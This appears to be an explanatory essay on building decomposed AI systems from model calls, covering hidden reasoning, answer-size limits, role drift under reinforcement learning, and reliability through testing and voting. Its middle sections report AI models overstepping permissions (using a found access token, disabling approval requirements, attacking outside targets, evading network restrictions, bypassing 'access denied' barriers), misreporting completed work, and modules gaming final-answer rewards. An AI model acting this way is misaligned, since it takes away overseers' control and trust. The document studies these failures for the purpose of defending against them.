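It isn't clear why Astra improved so much. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a report that the model sends text through some of its layers more than once before producing a word. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited their use of this technique. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that repeating layers adds hidden computation just as ordinary extra layers do, so a larger model would have the same effect. Subramani suspects that repetition helps more than the added depth alone would, because the network can retrieve facts stored in its early layers on a later pass.

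### Is any question small enough?

A frontier model used as a leaf probably doesn't do more than its subtask, but it could. The amount of hidden reasoning it has room for depends on the network and stays the same when the question gets easier. "In which state is Mount Diablo?" passes through the same layers as a question that needs five facts in a row, so the easy question leaves more capacity unused. If a system splits a ten-minute question into ten one-minute questions, each leaf has less to do but can do just as much as before.

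A smaller network is less able to do more than its subtask. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions where they had to follow one link and then retrieve a birth year. Most did little better than guessing, which would give 33.3%. Only models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did clearly better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. Commercial models of that size are usually trained on far more text, so they may do better, but they are still a safer choice than Astra for a leaf that shouldn't be able to work out the whole question.

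These tests measure what models can do when a question requires hidden steps, but not how often a leaf takes steps nobody asked for when given a plain lookup question. Such steps bring no benefit unless they improve the leaf's answer or its training has rewarded them. But neither an easy question nor a short answer is evidence that a leaf didn't take them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on tests of the model, notes that Astra writes empty or nearly empty reasoning more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI doesn't plan to offer Astra with its written reasoning switched off.

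### Could the leaf guess the whole question?

A leaf can't fit its answer to the original question without information about that question, which is another argument for isolated contexts. But isolation fails if the subtask gives the original question away. "In which state is Mount Diablo?" reveals little, but "Is Mount Diablo also in California?" reveals much more because of the word "also". A passage that compares the two peaks could also give the question away, however the subtask is worded.

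A builder can check for such clues by giving a separate model call the leaf's exact prompt and ten possible original questions, and asking which question the prompt came from. If the ten are equally plausible, a call with no clues will be right about 10% of the time. A score far above that means the leaf could also recognise the question. A low score is weaker evidence that it couldn't, since the leaf may be better at guessing than the model used in the test.

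A leaf that recognises the wider question may still ignore it. To test whether it does, the builder can change that question while keeping the subtask and the passage fixed. For example, if the prompt includes the original question, the builder can replace Mount Tamalpais with a peak in Nevada. The answer about Mount Diablo should stay the same, unlike in the input swap test, where the answer should change. Some of the passages should be ambiguous, because a passage that plainly names a state leaves little room for the wider question to affect the answer.

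Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look for the extra reasoning directly. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and every dot, removed what all examples shared, and had another model interpret the 50 strongest remaining words. They recovered the hidden intermediate values in 82–94% of cases without knowing the answers in advance. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum of two facts wrong, both facts were usually still visible and only the total was missing. If the same method found "Tamalpais" or "same state" inside a leaf that only had to place Mount Diablo, researchers would have good reason to suspect overreach. But all the problems in the study had clear intermediate values, and an argument about what the user probably wants might be much harder to recognise.

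### Facts that nobody requested

Extra information in an answer is easier to find, because it's in the trace. Another call can check whether the subquestion requires each statement in the answer. For a simple lookup, code can do this by rejecting any answer with more than one place name. The builder can then delete the extra statements and rerun the next call. If the final answer changes, the system was relying on information that its plan didn't call for.

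Deleting everything extra would be a mistake, though. If a leaf replies "California, but the passage is about Jamaica", the part about Jamaica is unrequested information that the system badly needs. It's better to give the leaf a separate field for doubts and decide in advance which calls will receive that field.

### What a short answer can carry

The surest way to keep extra information out of a leaf's answer is to allow only as many possible answers as the subtask needs. If a leaf can return only one of *N* values, its answer carries at most log₂ *N* bits. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, and each further bit doubles that number.

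| Permitted answer | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or No | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 50 states, or "not stated" | 51 | 5.7 bits |
| A probability from 0 to 1, to two decimal places | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| 200 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10,000²⁰⁰ | About 2,660 bits |

The last figure is too high for real English, because most words wouldn't make sense at a given point. If there were only eight equally likely words at each point, each word would carry three bits and the 200-word answer would carry 600, still 600 times as much as a Yes or No. Even if the content were fixed, 20 free choices between two synonyms would allow more than a million versions.

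Small departures from the permitted values add up. The paragraph-scoring calls in Ought's tutorial answer Yes or No, but the code passes on the probability of Yes, which carries several times as much information as the word. A Yes-or-No call that can also fail has three possible outcomes, so it can carry up to about 1.6 bits instead of 1. A hundred Yes-or-No calls can together pass 100 bits to the call that combines them.

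Restricting a leaf's answer limits what it passes on, but not what the network computes. A leaf that may only answer Yes or No to "Is Mount Diablo in California?" can still work out the whole comparison and choose an answer that produces a particular final result, because one bit is enough to decide it. Short answers are therefore good at keeping out extra information, but they do almost nothing to prevent a subanswer from being chosen this way. They also leave less room for deliberately hidden messages, although *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) mentions theoretical arguments that a tighter limit could make a model more likely to learn to hide messages.

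Bu and colleagues found that calls limited to a bare expression usually lost more accuracy than calls that could reason first. A bare "Yes" also gives a reader no reasoning to check. A system can largely avoid these problems by letting the leaf write out its reasoning, keeping that text in the trace, and passing only the final value to the next call.

### Actions nobody requested

A leaf with tools can overreach in ways that no limit on its final answer will prevent. OpenAI tested Astra on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools, and used an automated monitor to flag bad behaviour. In one task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra searched a running service's settings, found the service's secret access token, and used the token to read Slack messages as if it were the service. In another, a user wanted an hourly helper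 that would fix failing tests and merge the fixes. Astra gave the helper every available permission across the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off the approval requirement.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding mostly to overeagerness and to treating anything the instructions don't clearly forbid as allowed. The monitor raised serious flags, for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, in 34 tasks (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is rare for a single call, but some systems start a hundred subagents in one session. If each subagent independently had a 0.063% chance of taking such an action, about 6% of those sessions would include at least one. The monitor raised milder flags, which cover overreach and other faults such as overstated success, in 13.6% of tasks.

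The problem has appeared in models from more than one company. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 was sometimes too eager in coding and computer-use tasks and took risky actions without asking. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, says the model continued tasks without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done.

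The same model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within permitted limits. A builder has to strike the same balance with a leaf, because instructions to finish the subtask no matter what may produce fewer incomplete answers but more overreach.

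### Instructions and permissions

Clear limits in the specification make a model much less likely to go beyond its task. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the rates could differ on real systems.

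Rules about when to ask for approval reduced unwanted outcomes much more for one model than for another. In simulated workplaces that OpenAI designed to elicit mistakes, the rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra.

Removing a tool that a leaf doesn't need is safer than telling the leaf not to use it. The mountain lookup needs only a question and a passage, so it can run without web search, stored passwords or permission to change files. The leaf that investigated duplicate notifications probably needed the service's logs, but a builder could have withheld the access token. Withholding unneeded context is safer too, because a leaf can't pass on a customer's address that it never received.

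Someone has to check that the removal worked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models had internet access because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Mint reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours.

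A leaf that lacks a tool it needs may also look for a way around the restriction. In another OpenAI test, models met barriers such as "access denied" messages partway through office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. A leaf with few permissions should therefore be allowed to answer "blocked", so that it can stop without failing its specification.

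## What happens to the division of work when the system is trained on its final answers?

Clear instructions may not keep a module to its subtask if training rewards it for doing something else. Some builders train the modules of a decomposed system together by reinforcement learning. They run the system several times on each question and reward every run whose final answer is right. If a run scores above the average for that question, training makes every module more likely to write what it wrote in that run, whether or not it did its subtask.

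A reward for the final answer doesn't determine which module does what. Suppose a system has to multiply a number by six, and one module multiplies it by *a* before another multiplies the result by *b*. The designer wants *a* to be 2 and *b* to be 3, but any pair with a product of six would score just as well, including 6 and 1. Language models can divide a task in many more ways. In the mountain example, the lookups can find the two states, the splitting call can write the states into its subquestions, or the final call can answer from memory. All three earn the same reward if the answer is right, so training tends to strengthen whichever the system can reach most easily from where it starts.

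### Modules that didn't do what their names said

Researchers met this problem in neural module networks, which date from 2016. These systems turn a question or statement into a short program whose steps are small neural networks with names such as "find" or "count". For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, picks out the black ones, counts all the dogs and the black dogs, and checks whether the two numbers are equal. Researchers typically trained the modules together, using only the correct final answers.

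In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked whether the modules did their assigned jobs. For 536 statements about pairs of photographs, experts drew boxes around the objects each module should have picked out. The network judged 71.2% of statements correctly, almost the same as a similar model without modules (71.7%). But its modules' choices scored only 0.11 for agreement with the experts' boxes, out of a possible 0.89. In one case, "find" missed one of two dogs because it had taken over part of the job of "filter". In another, "find" produced meaningless probabilities for most of the image, but "count" still returned the right number.

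Three changes raised the agreement score to 0.47, and accuracy fell to 68.7%. The original counting module had access to the image's features, so it could do the finding itself. The researchers replaced it with a simpler module that had no such access. They also trained "find" and "filter" on labelled examples of their own tasks. Finally, they hid from each module the words of the statement it didn't need. When "find" was supposed to look for llamas but also received the word "eating", it selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because none was eating.

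Networks whose modules performed their assigned tasks were not always better at unfamiliar problems. On photographs, the least faithful network tended to do best on new kinds of program. On questions about text, however, supervising the modules raised the score on new kinds of question from 32.3 to 78.3.

Later work suggested that the parts of a system rarely take on different jobs just because they are separate. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that modules took on separate functions only when the connections between them were extremely sparse. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) examined about 20,000 trained models and found that modular systems trained as a whole specialised poorly, even though well-specialised ones would have performed better.

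### A reader that stops reading

Language model calls seem more likely to keep doing their assigned jobs, since they can follow written instructions before this training starts and usually exchange only text. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) tested two systems built from such calls in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* They say role drift occurs when a module moves away from its assigned job during training while the system's final score holds steady or rises.

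In their first system, one model turns a yes-or-no question into a search query, an ordinary search program fetches passages from Wikipedia, and a second model, the reader, answers from the passages. Both models have three billion parameters. After some initial training on examples, the researchers made ten passes through the training questions, rewarding the system only for correct final answers. They repeated the whole process with three random seeds, the starting numbers for the random choices made in training.

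They then gave the reader swapped passages that implied the opposite answer, including for the question about Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo. The reader's accuracy on swapped passages fell steadily from 0.86 to 0.54, where a reader that ignored its passages would have scored 0.506. These figures are from the paper's text, but its results table gives an average of 0.589 across the three runs near the end of training. After the correction for chance used earlier for swap tests, the share of questions on which the reader used its passages fell from about 72% to 7%, or to 17% with the table's figure.

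Meanwhile, the system's accuracy on ordinary questions rose to 44.7%. Cao and colleagues explain that the search program sometimes fetches a wrong passage, so answering from memory is often safer. The reader's instructions may also have contributed. The reader is supposed to report when the passages don't support an answer, but doing so earns no credit, while a guess is sometimes right. Such refusals may also be why the system scored below chance (50%) on yes-or-no questions.

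### A decomposer that writes in the answers

The second system answers questions that require several facts in a row. A decomposer with seven billion parameters receives the question and the passages, and writes subquestions for a solver with half a billion. It should use placeholders for anything the solver hasn't found yet. For the population of the country that contains Mount Everest, it should write "In which country is Mount Everest located?" and then "What is the population of #1?". If it wrote "What is the population of Nepal?" instead, it would be doing the solver's first step.

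Training on final answers raised the system's accuracy from about 24% to 55%, and the share of subquestions that contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%. Most of that rise came in a single pass after the fourth, when the share tripled. Subquestions with placeholders were often too hard for the small solver, so the system received more reward when the decomposer wrote the answer into the subquestion. Cao and colleagues conclude that the solver had become a mechanism for copying.

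The printed example is less extreme. The question is which other county borders the one containing Imperial, Texas. The decomposer wrote the intermediate answer, "Pecos County, Texas", into its second and third subquestions. This did the first step for the solver, which still had to find the neighbouring county, Crockett County, to answer correctly. If the 0.60 includes intermediate answers like this one, the solver probably did more than copy in many of those cases.

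The trace shows when an answer has been planted in a subquestion, but not when a module ignores its passages. A program could also look for planted answers by flagging any name in a subquestion that appears neither in the original question nor in the solver's earlier answers.

### Holding a module to its role

Cao and colleagues add a training penalty called Role Anchor to limit role drift. It uses two prompts for the same module. The role prompt describes the module's job, such as answering from the passages, and the neutral prompt omits most of that description. They use the difference between the model's predictions under the two prompts to measure the role prompt's effect.

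For each possible next token *v*, the method takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

*u*(*v*) = log [*p*(*v* | role prompt) / *p*(*v* | neutral prompt)].

A positive *u* means that the role prompt makes the token more likely. The method calculates *u* for the five tokens that the model currently finds most likely, then centres the values by subtracting their average:

*ū*(*v*) = *u*(*v*) − average of *u*.

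A frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning supplies the original values for the same tokens. The penalty is the average squared change:

*L* = average of [*ū*<sub>now</sub>(*v*) − *ū*<sub>before</sub>(*v*)]²,

taken over the five tokens and over every position in the module's output. Training then maximises the reward minus λ*L*, added up over the modules, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

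Suppose the reader's answer can begin with only three tokens, "Yes", "No" or "Unclear", and a swapped passage places Mount Diablo in Nevada, so the right answer is "No". The table lists invented probabilities for "Yes", "No" and "Unclear", in that order.

| State of the reader | Neutral prompt | Role prompt | *u* | *ū* | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | −1.10, 0.69, 0.69 | −1.19, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 |
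| Role prompt no longer has any effect | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.71 |
| Better under both prompts | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.12, 0.72, 0.16 | −1.32, 0.47, 0.47 | −1.19, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 |
| Worse under both prompts | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.76, 0.19, 0.05 | −0.22, 1.57, 1.57 | −1.19, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 |

Before training, the role prompt divides the probability of "Yes" by three and doubles the probabilities of "No" and "Unclear". In the second row, the role prompt has no effect, so the penalty is high. In the third row, the reader has improved, and the role prompt still favours "No" and "Unclear" over "Yes" by a factor of six. The values of *u* have all shifted by the same amount because probabilities must add up to one. Centring removes that shift, so the method doesn't penalise the improvement.

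The last row shows a weakness in the formula. The reader now answers "Yes" 76% of the time, against the evidence, and the penalty is still zero. Role Anchor preserves the *effect* of the role prompt, but a module can get worse at its job while that effect stays the same. This doesn't seem to have happened in the experiment, where the anchored reader kept following swapped passages. But a builder would need to run the swap test to check, since a low penalty isn't enough evidence.

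### What the penalty cost

The table compares the two ways of training near the end, averaged over three runs.

| Measure | Rewarded for final answers only (%) | With Role Anchor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader system: accuracy | 44.7 | 38.0 |
| Accuracy on swapped passages | 58.9 | 86.9 |
| Accuracy with an unrelated passage | 18.7 | 3.0 |
| Decomposer system: accuracy | 55.0 | 29.7 |
| Subquestions that contain the answer | 59.6 | 14.3 |
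| Accuracy with no passages | 5.0 | 8.0 |

The reader system lost 6.7 points, or about 12 of its 176 test questions. In separate runs that varied the penalty's strength, the weakest penalty raised accuracy from 34% to 41%. But the unanchored system in that comparison was 10 points less accurate than the one in the table, so it isn't clear that a weak penalty improves accuracy in general.

The decomposer system lost far more. Training on final answers had added 31.0 points to its accuracy, but with Role Anchor it added only 5.7. Cao and colleagues calculated the loss separately for each seed and found that 86% of the gain disappeared, plus or minus 19 points, while the average gains give 82%. They interpret the 86% as the share of the improvement that depended on the decomposer doing the solver's work.

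That reading assumes the penalty blocked only the drift. The researchers checked whether successive updates to the decomposer's parameters pointed in the same direction. Without the penalty, they strongly did, just as the planted answers rose sharply. With the penalty, successive updates were nearly as unrelated as random ones. This could mean that the decomposer had little else to learn once it couldn't plant answers, as the researchers believe. It could also mean that the penalty stopped it from learning much at all, in which case the 86% would overstate the share due to drift.

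The role that the penalty protects was also weakly defined. Before training, the role prompts lowered the decomposer's share of planted answers from 21% to 13% and raised the reader's accuracy on swapped passages from 58.0% to 65.9%. The decomposer's "neutral" prompt still calls the model a question decomposer and tells it to use placeholders. The role prompt mainly adds a good and a bad example and forbids writing in answers. If a role prompt has little effect or the wrong effect before training, Role Anchor will preserve that.

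The experimental setup made the decomposer unusually likely to drift. The researchers deliberately paired it with a weak solver to increase the pressure, and let it read the passages, so it could plant answers. Giving the passages only to the solver would remove most of that opportunity without a training penalty, though the plan might be worse. Cao and colleagues tried neither this nor a stronger solver, and their largest model had seven billion parameters. Role Anchor also requires access to a model's weights and token probabilities, so builders who can use a frontier model only through its developer's interface can't apply it.

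### The same drift in other systems

Other researchers have independently found the reader's drift. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a model to search medical sources and support its answers with citations. Rewarding it only for right answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. When the researchers replaced the search results with irrelevant text, this model's accuracy fell by only 5 points, so it evidently didn't need the sources much. A combined quality score rose during the same training, so anyone who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

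Chen and colleagues then gave credit for a right answer only if a separate model judged that the citation for every claim supported it. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%, so in this case keeping the model to its evidence did not reduce accuracy. The new model also lost 17 points when its sources were irrelevant. Unlike Role Anchor, which discourages change, this reward encourages the model to get better at using evidence. *GRACE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. When only the task score was rewarded, that score rose but the faithfulness of the model's steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Both improved when the researchers also rewarded faithful steps. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) uses the model's own probabilities to build a reward meant to favour answers that depend on the retrieved documents.

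A planner can also end up doing almost all the work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a planner and a reasoner that shared one final reward. After training, the reasoner mostly copied or summarised the planner's messages, and sometimes returned nothing. Accuracy slipped from 75.0% to 74.4%, so this isn't quite role drift, but the division of work collapsed in the same way. Part of the cause was that the training formula divides each run's update by its number of turns. If a run with two turns and a run with four earn the same reward, each turn in the shorter run counts twice as much. Training therefore favours short runs, and runs in which the reasoner contributes nothing tend to be short.

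### Rewarding each module separately

Giving each module its own reward doesn't necessarily keep it to its role, because many such rewards are designed to work out which module helped the final score. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) gives every component a local reward, fitted so that outputs leading to better final results score higher. This improved the performance of five different systems. But a decomposer that planted an answer would still earn a high local reward, because doing so raises the final result.

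*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves a more general version of this point. When several agents share one reward, each agent's update is also affected by chance variation in what the others do. Rewards based on an agent's own contribution reduce that noise, but on average they change the system in the same direction as the shared reward. Training can therefore be faster, but it still favours the same division of work.

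A reward has to depend on how a module did its job to protect that module's role. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) used a stronger model as a coach, which scored every action from 0 to 10 based on the agent's role and inputs. If one agent couldn't find a file that an earlier agent should have saved, the coach gave the earlier agent a lower score. With this training, a system of three small models improved from 49.2% to 66.7% on competition mathematics. On data-science tasks, the agents kept improving at predicting numbers but lost their early gains at sorting items into categories. The coach had scored the number tasks higher, and the researchers suspect that the agents learned to exploit this. With only six test tasks, the pattern could be partly chance. Bias in a coach's scores can still distort the division of work, much as a reward for final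 answers can.

Another option is to train only some of the modules. For *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), a large open model, the developers trained the orchestrator, which delegates the work, and kept its subagents frozen. They point out that a right final answer doesn't guarantee that every subagent worked correctly. The orchestrator could still drift during training, and one risk was that it would do everything itself. The developers therefore rewarded it for starting subagents. Since that could encourage it to start many pointless ones, they also rewarded it for subtasks that the subagents finished. They gradually reduced both rewards to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the overall result. Freezing the solver wouldn't have solved the problem in Cao and colleagues' experiment either, because the decomposer planted the answers.

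*Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) trains its planner and its answering model in turn, with separate rewards, because either a bad plan or bad execution could cause a low answer score. Such work is still uncommon. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), found few methods that assign credit to an orchestrator's decisions or to individual messages.

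### Who decides what the right division is?

All of these remedies assume the designer's division of work is worth keeping. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, found that it may not be the best one for the solver. Their system has to find a program that turns one list of numbers into another, such as [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The labelled solution subtracts 2 from each number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. A decomposer proposes the list the first step should produce, here [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], and a solver writes the code for that step.

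Zenkner and colleagues trained one decomposer to imitate the labelled steps, and another both to imitate them and to propose steps that made the right code easier for the solver to write. The second decomposer matched the labelled steps less often, but the solver did better with its proposals and solved some tasks that it failed when given the labelled steps themselves. When the researchers removed the labelled steps from training, the decomposer's proposals degenerated. They matched the labels only 2–9% of the time, and the system solved fewer than 20% of its test tasks, though this result comes from a single training run.

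Training on final answers can improve the steps in between. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whether a solution was right, and although only the verdict was rewarded, the models also got better at finding the first mistake. On records of agents at work, two reasoning models improved by 5.4 and 4.5 points. These gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics, where judging an answer usually requires checking each step.

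Rewarding a system for its final answers can strengthen the work its parts were meant to do when there is no easier way to get the answer. If one part is meant to answer questions from a passage, for example, a builder could try to keep it from relying on memory by training it on passages about invented places.

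## Can testing and repetition make a leaf trustworthy?

A builder who can't see how a leaf works can still measure how often it is right. That rate has to be very high, because errors add up over a run. Suppose a system makes *s* leaf calls, each independently right with probability *p*, and the final answer is right only if every call is. The system then succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*s*</sup>.

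| Chance that each call is right | 100 calls all right | 1,000 calls all right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Real systems don't fit this formula exactly. A later call sometimes corrects an earlier mistake. Some calls are also harder than others, so the builder has to multiply their separate probabilities. A single call that is right only half the time then halves the system's chance of success, however good the other calls are.

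### How many tests are enough?

If a leaf's true error rate is *e*, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For small error rates, this probability falls to 5% when *n* × *e* is about 3. After *n* tests without a failure, a builder can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

Suppose a run takes 1,000 calls and the builder will accept at most a 5% chance of any failure. The error rate per call can then be no more than about 0.05/1,000, or one in 20,000. Establishing that takes about 60,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the builder needs about 95,000 in total, with no second failure. Someone also has to know the right answer to every test question.

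Engineers have long faced the same problem with ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a control system that must fail in no more than one of a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They conceded that testing is more practical for a system that is used rarely and can be tested quickly. Many leaves are like this, since a builder can run thousands of calls at once.

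The 3/*n* bound applies only to inputs like those in the tests. If all 60,000 passages describe American mountains, the bound does not cover the passage on Jamaica's Mount Diablo. A leaf that answers from memory could also pass all of those tests, so the set should include swapped passages.

### A million calls without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got a small model through more than a million consecutive steps without an error. Their system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks to the third of three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, models that wrote out the whole solution in one call usually succeeded with up to five or six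 disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero.

MAKER uses a separate call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The strategy is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The leaf returns its move and the new position, and code pastes both into the next prompt, which includes no earlier moves or positions.

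The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, because it was the cheapest commercial model for the job. The model made roughly one error per thousand steps. MAKER reduced this rate by sampling each move several times and accepting an answer only when it was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.

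To see why a small lead is enough, suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and all wrong votes are for the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Let *k* be the lead required. If the right answer wins after *w* wrong votes, it has received *w* + *k* votes, and that particular sequence has probability *p*<sup>*w*+*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*w*</sup>. Now reverse every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins instead, with probability *p*<sup>*w*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*w*+*k*</sup>. The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as its mirror image. Since this holds for every such pair, the right answer is also that many times as likely to win overall. Its chance of winning is therefore

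1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is about 0.001, and its cube is about one in a billion.

| Lead required | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Most steps need only three votes, so the entire run takes a little over three million calls. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

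### Why one move per call?

Voting works best when each call does very little. A call that makes *m* moves gets them all right with probability *p*<sup>*m*</sup>, and two long answers count as the same vote only if they match in every move. By the researchers' formula, the cost of a run is proportional to

*s* × *k* / (*p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>(2*p* − 1)),

so it grows exponentially with *m*. For *p* = 0.999 and a fixed lead of three, calls of 1,000 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much in total as calls of one move, and calls of 10,000 moves about 22,000 times as much.

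Calls of 100 moves would cost only about 10% more, so the formula alone doesn't require splitting the task so finely. But the formula treats *p* as fixed, and in practice models make more mistakes per move as their answers get longer, so short calls help keep *p* high.

### The step that took 18 votes

The formula assumes that errors on the same step are independent. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found no step that was wrong both times. This is encouraging, but at one error per thousand steps, each run would have contained only about ten errors. Even if a tenth of errors tended to repeat, a sample of ten would show no repeats about 35% of the time.

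The full million-step run was a much larger test. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. When the researchers kept very long replies and repaired broken formats, they found many more such steps. In one long reply, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. The strategy leaves only one legal move, but the model counted three and kept rechecking them until it reached the 2,048-token limit. Discarding such replies removed some of the repeated errors, which mattered more than the small improvement in the average error rate.

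Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one list began with 14 and ended with 2, so disk 2 was on top. In the wrong replies, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of these replies then put 13 at the start of the list and others at the end. MAKER counts two answers as the same only if both the move and the new position match, so votes for the mistaken move were split between two candidates. This may have helped the right answer, which eventually won. Its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples afterwards.

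A single clean run of the puzzle is also limited evidence. At 95% confidence, the run alone rules out only success rates below 5%. The voting record is better evidence because the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round, as the formula predicts.

### An easy kind of leaf

Several features of the Hanoi task made voting effective. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so no leaf had to work out how to solve the puzzle, and anyone who can write that strategy into a prompt could also write it as a few lines of code. Every position has a well-defined right move, and code can check whether two answers match. The same is true of the question "In which state is Mount Diablo?" but not of a request to summarise a contract, because two good summaries will almost never be identical. The researchers suggest that another model could judge whether two answers mean the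 same thing, but that would add another neural network call to trust.

They distinguish between executing a plan and having the insight to make one, and they claim success only for execution. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, which also has exact answers, they let model calls split the problems themselves, with votes on both the splits and the answers. This method solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

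Voting can fail even with a supplied strategy and exact answers. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried one-move calls and the same lead of three votes on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which equal numbers of red and blue checkers have to swap sides along a row with one empty cell. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved it.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move (%) | With voting (%) | With voting and lookahead (%) |
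|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Success depended on whether a puzzle contained certain hard positions. The results did not get steadily worse down the table, as they would have if length were the problem. GPT-5.2 was almost always right on most moves, but with 15 checkers it got some positions wrong more than half the time. When it was wrong, it had usually chosen a correct move and then miscopied the row, for example by adding a checker to a long block of identical letters. In the Hanoi puzzle every disk has its own number, which probably makes the position easier to copy.

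Pushkin and Abbé tested MAKER's voting without its rule for discarding replies. MAKER's format check rejects any position that doesn't contain all 20 disks exactly once, and a similar check would presumably have rejected rows of the wrong length. The experiment is therefore a fair test of voting but not of MAKER as a whole.

Their remedy makes the leaf's task larger. When the votes on a move disagree, each further call predicts eight moves ahead, starting from the current position or the one before. The system then votes on what these predictions imply for the disputed move. With 15 checkers, this used more than five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. The longer calls are also harder to check because each covers more than a single move.

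### When most of the samples are wrong

The voting formula works just as well for a popular mistake as for a popular right answer.

| Chance that one sample is right | Right after voting, lead of 3 | Right after voting, lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 23% | 2% |

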